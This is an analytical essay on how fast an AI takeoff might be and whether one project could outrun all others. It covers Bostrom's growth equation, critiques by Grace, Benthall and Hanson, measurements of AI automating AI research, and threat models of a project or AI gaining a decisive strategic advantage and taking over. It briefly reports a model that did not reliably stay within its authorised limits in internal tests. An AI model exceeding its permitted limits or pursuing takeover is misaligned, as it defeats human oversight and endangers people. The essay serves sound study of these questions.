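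Even if algorithms were hard to improve, Bostrom thought an AI could gain much from hardware and data that were already available. At first, twice the money would buy twice the computers, but the price might then rise as more people competed to run digital minds. Over several years, companies could build new chip factories, and customised processors might improve performance another ten- or hundredfold.

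Thorstad accepts that developers could improve emulations quickly at first, or give an AI more to read, but thinks Bostrom infers too much from such cases. The first improvements to a new technology are often easy, but that is no reason to expect them to be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom conceded that emulations would soon become harder to improve. Still, early gains don't have to last if they bring an AI to the point where it can take over its own development. The argument then depends on how close that point is and what changes once an AI reaches it.

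### Effort before and after crossover

Bostrom divided optimization power into the AI's own effort, the effort of the project building it, and whatever effort from the rest of the world the project can use:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world).

In the first phase of the takeoff, most of this effort comes from people. It grows because a human-level machine looks promising: researchers work harder, investors pay for more of them, and the project buys more computers. Bostrom expected the sharpest rise if a small project took the world by surprise, though some of the new effort would go to its competitors. The second phase begins at crossover, when the AI contributes more than everyone else put together. From then on, each gain in the AI's ability brings a proportional gain in the effort that goes into improving it.

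Much of the first phase has come early. Four companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, and ten times that would be roughly 6% of the world's economic output. A rush of money may also achieve less than Bostrom supposed. Grace chose renewable energy as a test case before she knew the results. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found hardly responded, and she called some of them "shockingly straight". She hadn't looked into why, and a single case isn't conclusive.

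Grace also used Google as an example to show how far most organisations are from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google would supply most of what it needs to improve itself only if its products also organised its employees' thoughts and ran most of their daily lives, so that a 10% improvement in everything might make them nearly 10% more productive.

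A small calculation shows what crossover does by itself. Let outside effort stay at 9, let the AI's own effort equal its intelligence, I, which starts at 1, and let recalcitrance stay at 10. With time in years,

dI/dt = (9 + I)/10, which gives I = 10e^(t/10) − 9.

| Year | Intelligence, and the AI's own effort | Outside effort | Gain per year | Gain as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 100% |
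| 5.9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 20 | 65 | 9 | 7.4 | 11% |

Crossover comes at 5.9 years, when intelligence is growing only 1.8 times as fast as at the start. Its percentage growth rate has fallen by then, and keeps falling towards 10% a year. Someone watching the AI's progress would see no sign that it had passed crossover.

Falling recalcitrance could produce a jump. If it drops from 10 to 1 at crossover, the AI becomes a thousand times as intelligent in about six years instead of 62. For this to happen in four months, recalcitrance would have to fall by a factor of nearly 200.

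If recalcitrance were 0.1 throughout, instead of starting at 10, crossover in this example would come after three weeks. But the outside researchers would also be progressing a hundred times as fast, and the takeoff would be under way before the AI was doing much of the work.

More effort could also produce a jump, depending on where it comes from. If outside effort rises from 9 to 90 at crossover, intelligence immediately grows 5.5 times as fast, but the AI is no longer the main contributor and takes another six years to regain that position. A surge in the AI's own effort would better support Bostrom's argument. The AI's owner could run a great many copies of it, but they would produce a surge only if the new model were suddenly much better at research than the last one.

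### A thousandfold in eighteen months

Bostrom used a box in the same chapter to work through two cases. In the simpler one, the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance is a constant, k. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence, I, grows exponentially, as e^(t/k). The doubling time depends on k and could be seconds or decades.

His other case has a definite timescale. It rests on these assumptions:

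- Before crossover, outside effort is constant at c and the AI's own effort is too small to count.
- The AI's capacity nevertheless doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software.
- Recalcitrance must therefore be falling in proportion to 1/I, since the same effort produces ever larger gains.
- After crossover, the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself, outside effort continues, and recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way.

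Before crossover, then, dI/dt = cI. After it,

dI/dt = (c + I)I.

Total effort has doubled by the crossover and keeps rising. The next four doublings take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration and noted that physical limits would intervene.

Even with these generous assumptions, the result is a moderate takeoff. The acceleration comes mainly from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stopped falling at crossover, a thousandfold gain would take about 13 years.

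Bostrom inferred that recalcitrance was falling because progress was steady under what he took to be constant effort, but effort was rising. In chip research, it rose by about 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35%. Recalcitrance still fell almost as steeply as he assumed, because each researcher's work added more transistors than before, though a smaller percentage. AI software looks less favourable to his argument. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues prefer, effort and efficiency both tripled every year, which implies constant recalcitrance. An AI improving its own software would then grow exponentially, but would not reach infinity in finite time.

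The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and gives such delays as one reason an extremely sudden takeoff is unlikely. On Bostrom's curve, the third doubling after crossover takes less than three months. Developers have faster ways to improve a finished model, but an AI that needed retraining for each large gain would soon fall behind the curve.

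### Grace's missing steps

Grace rewrote the chapter's argument as ten steps, some of which she had to supply herself, and said she didn't think the argument held. She found the most controversial step to be that either progress is explosive even before crossover or crossover is close. A later step is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 6* calls the chapter's case for speed "weak", arguing that developers have probably used up the spare hardware and data on the way to human-level AI, and that each can give only a one-time boost anyway. Hardware in general may keep improving, but that helps every software project. The case for a fast takeoff then depends on an enormous increase in effort. Promising projects often attract a lot of attention and money, but none has come to rival the whole world at producing what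 it needs. The commenter doesn't claim that a fast takeoff is impossible, but asks how much effort would grow and where crossover lies, since at least one of the answers would have to be unusual for a fast takeoff to happen.

This is the best criticism of the chapter as Bostrom wrote it. Bostrom could reply that the AI has to outdo only the people whose work contributes to it, and most of the world's researchers don't work on any one AI. That is much easier if the AI can replace researchers and run in many copies. But his definition of crossover is stricter, because it requires the AI to contribute more than outsiders "across all significant dimensions of improvement". A company that automates its programmers but still buys all its chips has not reached crossover by that definition.

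### Benthall's limits on prediction

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked the lower half of the fraction. He pointed out that an AI's growth can be merely linear if recalcitrance rises along with its intelligence. The example above shows how. Let recalcitrance be 9 + I, so that it still starts at 10. Effort is also 9 + I, and the two cancel:

dI/dt = (9 + I)/(9 + I) = 1.

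The AI gains one unit a year for ever. It passes crossover after eight years, and nothing changes.

Bostrom wrote that developers often make the easiest improvements first, and that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately increasing recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. Benthall was therefore wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. But Bostrom's mathematics covers only constant and falling recalcitrance, and the omission matters because rising recalcitrance can make growth slower than exponential. If the AI supplies all the effort and recalcitrance rises as I^q, growth follows the earlier equation dy/dt = y^p with p = 1 − q, which is slower than exponential for any positive q.

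Benthall then asked whether recalcitrance really would rise, using prediction as his test. He assumed that any AI that becomes more intelligent must get better at predicting, and he described an ideal predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. It starts from the prior, P(H), which is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand. Benthall found four ways to predict better and thought an AI could not get far with any of them by modifying itself.

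| Improvement | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Calculate more accurately | No calculation can be better than perfect |
| Calculate faster | The hardware sets a maximum speed |
| Start from a better prior | Without data, the AI has no way to know which prior is better |
| Get better data | The AI has to interact with the world |

He concluded that an AI would mostly need faster hardware and better data, and that people worried about AI should turn to policy on data access and storage. He also said the argument wasn't decisive.

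Benthall's argument works well against an AI that grows vastly more intelligent just by thinking in a sealed box, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI buys computers and reads the internet. The limits on accuracy and speed exist, but Benthall didn't show that a human-level AI would be near them. The point about priors is also less damaging than it looks. Researchers can't choose a better way of learning without evidence, but they can try several on data they already have and keep the one that works best. They came to favor the transformer over older network designs this way, and an AI could run the same kind of comparison.

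His point about data has held up best, because an AI still has to wait for a trial to find out how a new drug affects patients.

### A fraction without units

A more basic complaint is that nobody can put numbers into the equation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses without saying so. He uses it to mean a single number in his growth equation, but an ability to do all the intellectual work that people do when he argues that a superhuman AI would be good at designing AIs. If intelligence is many separate skills, there may be no single quantity for the equation to describe. Treating it as a single number like an IQ score has a different problem, since a machine could have a high score and still be bad at building AIs.

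One reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* replied that an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. This is right, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose an AI needs programming skill, x, and judgement about which experiments to run, y, and that each helps it improve the other:

dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx.

In the long run both abilities grow exponentially, at the rate √(ab). A feedback loop therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability, but one weak link slows growth a lot. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, both grow at only about 10% a year, even though programming responds strongly to judgement.

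The lack of a unit causes more trouble for recalcitrance, which, like p in the earlier equation, depends on the scale of measurement. If intelligence doubles every year under constant effort, recalcitrance is falling, but on a logarithmic scale the same progress makes it constant. Grace was right to mark the equation as true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. A forecaster can use the equation to organise assumptions, but not as evidence for them.

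The equation was still useful because it separates quantities that people can try to measure. Economists have since replaced intelligence with software efficiency and optimization power with research effort, and their parameter r takes the place of Bostrom's recalcitrance. The remaining difficulty is finding out how much of the research effort AI now supplies.

### How much AI research AI does

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude takes the main role while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in their ratings affects the result.

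Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The work that people still lead may also be the hardest part. On the other hand, the 26% excludes Claude's help as an assistant in work that researchers lead themselves.

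OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, in "Research acceleration". It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Outsiders can't repeat either company's measurements, because both depend on internal records.

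The question for takeoff speed is whether all this automation has made progress faster. In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR, which Anthropic invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, published a newer estimate on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

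The estimate is quite uncertain. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's index of test results gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that this index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR's finding conflicts less with Anthropic's than it seems to, since METR's range extends well below 2 and Anthropic was looking for a doubling that lasted.

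Readers also have to take much of METR's analysis on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying this evidence could help other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, and said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thought growth in computing power did not explain it. These figures allow a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to crossover. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and progress is proportional to effort, then AI supplies 0.8 of the 2 units, or 40%. The share is 18% at the bottom of METR's range and 53% at the top, which is just past crossover. So Anthropic may be fairly near crossover in this loose sense, with progress only two or three times as fast as before.

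Bostrom's sum treats the AI's effort and the researchers' effort as separate contributions, but at Anthropic they are not separate. Diario Popular reports that the researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Progress might fall by about half without the AI, but it might almost stop without the researchers because, according to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. An assistant like this multiplies other people's work, so even if most of the speed comes from AI, the AI may be far from able to continue alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

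In informal polls in October, a few of Anthropic's staff put the effect much higher, saying that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. The company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. If every researcher had sped up twelvefold, then in the earlier model of research, where thinking and computing power both contribute to progress, thinking would account for only about a quarter of research effort. Most of the rest would be computing power for experiments, which an AI can't increase just by thinking faster.

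## Whether one project would outrun all others

If AI someday speeds up research far more than it does now, several companies might advance together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected one project to get far ahead of the rest, and that claim needs a separate argument. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". He could imagine the whole AI industry growing very quickly. But if developers followed common standards and shared most of their content, he found it hard to see how one of them could get vastly ahead.

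In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way, because the genes behind better human brains never reached them. So the dispute is partly about whether rival AI projects could acquire each other's advances, as countries can but separate species cannot.

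### Why gains might stay at home

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought competing AIs were more like species, mainly because their designs were so different. He expected such AIs to have trouble exchanging both knowledge and changes to their code. An AI can install an improvement in itself directly, but it has to translate the improvement before selling it to an AI built another way.

He allowed that a new general-purpose algorithm might be worth selling to AIs that understood what it was for and how to build it in. But an AI that understood this much could already do AI theory, the ability he expected to set off the real explosion. Such trade would therefore require many AIs to reach that level before any took off. He also thought cheap computing power would discourage trade in finished knowledge, because an AI could redo the learning itself from the raw data.

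His other argument was that the more of its own supply chain a technology contains, the less stable a race to develop it becomes. He imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950, and guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because computing depends on chip factories. A machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself, would not have this weakness. If it also contained an emulated researcher, it would not need outside scientists either.

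Suppose emulations run 10,000 times as fast as people, and one country gets them a day before anyone else. Its researchers would have 27 years of thinking time in that day. Even a lead of fifty minutes would give them about a year, which may be long enough to find the next improvement. Yudkowsky did not think this future likely. He also agreed that the advantage would disappear if emulations arrived while computers were still too slow to run them quickly.

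Yudkowsky thought a global takeoff would leave people behind too. AIs might sell improvements to one another, but nobody could install them in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would endanger those institutions by exterminating people. This disagreement is separate from the one about locality, so evidence that a takeoff would be global doesn't show that it would be safe.

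### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson began with a more general question. When several firms compete to make the next version of a product, how much better than the others will the best one be? His list of factors included these:

| Widens the winner's lead | Narrows it |
|---|---|
| Competitors have very different resources | Competitors need inputs from one another |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Information about the best design leaks |
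| Whoever seizes a resource first can defend it cheaply | Shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Firms own large shares in one another |
| Laws stop competitors from sharing information or inputs | Society steps in to prevent a few firms from winning too much |

Having more competitors has two opposite effects, since it puts the best one further above the average but closer to the second best. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list of factors and suggested several more. Of his additions, he paid most attention to how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly each competitor's output feeds into its next improvement.

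Hanson thought the factors in the right-hand column had grown stronger over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected AI designs to converge as other technologies had. Cars once ran on steam and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes, but developers who stick with unusual standards tend to lose out.

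In a 1999 essay, Robin Hanson had argued that futurists expect new technologies to be far too self-sufficient. They imagine independent colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. He wrote that a local takeoff requires a field in which a small group can keep making progress without advances elsewhere, and in which that progress is enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that computers were already fairly self-sufficient, since a typical machine did hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialised ones. His example is now out of date, because someone who uses a chatbot sends each question to a data centre full of specialised chips. The chatbot's maker probably bought those chips from Nvidia, which relies on TSMC to make them.

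A model by Ben Hoffman makes the role of trade more precise. In Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an AI's intelligence rises with

X = S^α · H^β,

where S is the quality of its software and H the amount of its hardware. The AI can improve its own software, or it can earn money and buy hardware. It improves fastest if it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software. If both exponents are equal, it should spend half its effort working for money, and this remains true if hardware gets cheaper or its wages rise.

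Hoffman argues that self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the fastest route to progress. An AI that could improve faster by trading would have to keep pace with the wider economy. But buying hardware doesn't by itself keep projects level. If developers share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable. If they keep their algorithms secret, the leader may get well ahead even though it buys its chips from the same supplier as everyone else.

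Hanson also worried that expecting a single winner could be self-fulfilling. If each side believes the other wants total victory, neither will share anything, and whoever is ahead will use the lead as a weapon. Yudkowsky said this was true only of technologies with a certain rate of progress. If progress is gentle, nobody gets far ahead even without sharing. If it is steeper, one project pulls away unless the projects share. If it has "upward cliffs", a project may share everything until one day it makes a discovery that lets it take over. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third. Hanson answered that such an exceptional claim needed a very good argument, which he had not yet seen.

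### Two lists of conditions

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the dispute into two extreme scenarios, each with its own conditions.

| Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|
| AI designs differ so much that projects trade little of what their AIs learn | Successful designs are alike, and AIs freely trade knowledge and code |
| Leading projects keep most of their research secret | An AI gains far more by selling an innovation than by keeping it |
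| There are few leading projects | There are very many |
| One project pushes k above 1 with a basic improvement that no rival has | Most of each AI's improvement comes from the wider economy or published research |
| The AI can spread across more hardware and still act as one system | A large AI has to split into parts that pursue their own goals |
| Ability rises steeply near the end, turning a seven-day lead into a gulf | Laggards catch up cheaply, so leads stay small |

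Some conditions from each column could hold at once. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, but he admitted this was mostly because he expected very high returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the returns are high enough, the other conditions hardly matter. In an example he called too extreme even for him, someone finds a simple trick that brings superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds later, and no rival is likely to find the same trick in that time.

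The variety of AI designs, Yudkowsky's main argument in 2008, had become a lesser reason for expecting one project to outrun all others. He respected Hanson's case for convergence. He also took a global takeoff significantly more seriously after seeing open-source chess programs improve faster because their developers shared algorithms. He added that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide, for instance by giving a careful project enough money and researchers to stay ahead.

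So by 2013, Yudkowsky's belief in locality followed from his belief in high returns and was not really an independent premise. Someone who expects lower returns has no reason to share his confidence in a single winner and has to assess the other conditions one at a time.

### How a lead depends on speed

If two projects follow the same growth curve, one a fixed time behind the other, the gap in ability between them depends on how quickly ability doubles.

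| Ability doubles every | A rival one week behind trails by a factor of | A rival three months behind trails by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Month | 1.2 | 8 |
| Week | 2 | About 8,000 |

A three-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if ability doubles every year, but it might be overwhelming if ability doubles every week. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead becomes a hundredfold advantage only if ability doubles about once a day.

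If growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in ability. For example, if an AI's ability after t months is 12/(12 − t), it would reach infinity after a year. A rival three months behind would trail by a factor of 1.25 at the start, 2 after nine months and 4 after eleven.

Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. Hanson reasoned that because the world has roughly ten billion people, an AI would need about ten billion times one person's capacity to take it over. He thought that even twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would be nowhere near enough, since together they would multiply it by only about a million. His standard is probably too strict, since a small group with much better weapons can defeat a far larger one. But the comparison with the whole world is useful, because a project could be far ahead of the next AI company and still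 be unable to overpower everyone.

Bostrom called that power a decisive strategic advantage and devoted his fifth chapter to it. He noted that in past races for important technologies, the runner-up had usually been a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, projects might or might not overlap, and in a slow one several would probably advance together.

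In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to get from the human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If its closest rival starts six months later, the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches crossover. This takeoff lasts a year, so a takeoff can be local without being hard. But the example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader during that year.

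A project might also have a large lead and not use it to take over. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not try to rule the world. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so it is unclear whether it could have succeeded. Bostrom thought an AI might hesitate less than a government, whose members disagree among themselves and fear the consequences of failure.

The leading project might be a government's. Carl Shulman, in a post for the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* points out that the case for the United States to race China depends on several separate premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage at all.

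*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019, AI Impacts) responds to people who think a gradual takeoff rules out a single winner. They argue that one project can't produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, that trade and theft spread technology, and that coalitions form against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that each month of lead is worth more when progress speeds up, so a lead that would have been harmless at a slower pace can become decisive.

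Whether he is right depends on whether copying speeds up too. Suppose the leader's own research improves its AI 10% a month faster than its rival's does, and the rival, by copying, closes a quarter of the remaining gap each month, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gap levels off at a factor of about 1.5. If research becomes ten times as fast and copying stays the same, the gap levels off at a factor of about 55. But AI could also speed up copying, for example by working out a competitor's methods from its products.

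A slower takeoff also gives other people more time to interfere. When Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years, Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of. The Manhattan Project is evidence for both views. It hid the atomic bomb from the public for three years, but not from Soviet spies, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American design.

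### The record so far

Incompatibility between projects' designs is the condition for a local takeoff that has most clearly failed to hold. Nearly all the leading language models are versions of the transformer, which researchers at Google invented and published. Engineers who move between AI companies can still use most of what they know.

Yudkowsky was right in the narrow sense that nobody can cut a skill out of one network and paste it into a network with a different structure. But developers can pass on some of what a model has learned by training another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples, then used them to turn a small language model from Meta into a passable assistant called Alpaca.

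DeepSeek provided stronger evidence in 2025 with its reasoning model, R1. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of the Alibaba models then solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A similar Alibaba model that learned by trial and error, much as R1 had, solved 47%. In this case, copying worked better than self-improvement. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to share data and redo the learning themselves. In a way they do, but the data now include the reasoning of other AIs.

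Secrecy has not stopped ideas from spreading either. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did slightly better than o1 on a mathematics competition, and published its method.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading models. The lead on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. These figures suggest that the first company to have AI do most of its research will have close rivals. They can't show what would happen after that, because people did most of the research during those years. If ability began to double every month, a rival four months behind would trail by a factor of 16.

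Other kinds of AI might also narrow the leader's advantage. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the first fully general system might arrive in a world already full of powerful AI. In that case, a project trying to seize power would face opponents with capable AI of their own.

Other conditions for a local takeoff have come closer to being met. There are few leading projects, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. These companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but the 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted both, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Anthropic also kept much of the evidence behind METR's analysis private, and knowledge of how to automate AI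 research would matter most in a local takeoff.

Companies also have unreleased models, so public rankings may understate the leader's advantage. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The following month, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model that the public could not use. A company can use such a model for its own research while its rivals can neither buy access to it nor train on its answers.

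A company that keeps its model private gives up revenue, though. Yudkowsky illustrates his global scenario with Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the proceeds to buy other people's books. AI companies are in a similar position while they need revenue from customers to pay for chips. This would change if a model became so useful for research that a company gained more by keeping it than by selling it. Faster self-improvement would make that more likely, so here too, whether one project pulls ahead depends on the speed of takeoff.

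### Protein structure prediction as a test

Yudkowsky also gave a more specific test, based on the protein structure problem. In an extremely global takeoff, nobody could solve 90% of the problem before somebody else could solve 88%. In an extremely local one, solving it could open the way to nanotechnology and so help cause the steep late rise in ability that turns a small lead into a very large one.

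DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins in 2020. The organisers of the main prediction contest ranked groups by how far their results exceeded the average. DeepMind's total was 244, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, had 91. One project had jumped far ahead of the others, which would not be expected in the global scenario.

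DeepMind's lead soon shrank. Baker's group drew on DeepMind's outline of its approach to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2 in accuracy. Both teams published their methods in July 2021, less than eight months after the contest. DeepMind released its code, and a year later it offered free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. This catching up fits the global scenario, although DeepMind made it much easier by choosing to share its work.

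No one gained overwhelming power as a result. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs to turn the work into medicines. These are large rewards, but they gave Alphabet no means of dominating other companies, let alone governments.

AlphaFold therefore refutes the idea that an AI must be generally intelligent to predict protein structures, and that the first project to predict them will soon be far more powerful than everyone else. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he never claimed this of a specialised program, since the AI in his scenario had already improved itself enormously and could also design new molecular machines.

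Specialised programs have since made progress on design too. In 2023 Baker's group described RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins for purposes such as binding to a chosen target, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of them worked. Researchers still have to make and test the candidates, and nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. A superintelligence might need far fewer tests, but that depends entirely on how capable it is, and the solution of the protein structure problem is no longer evidence for the claim.
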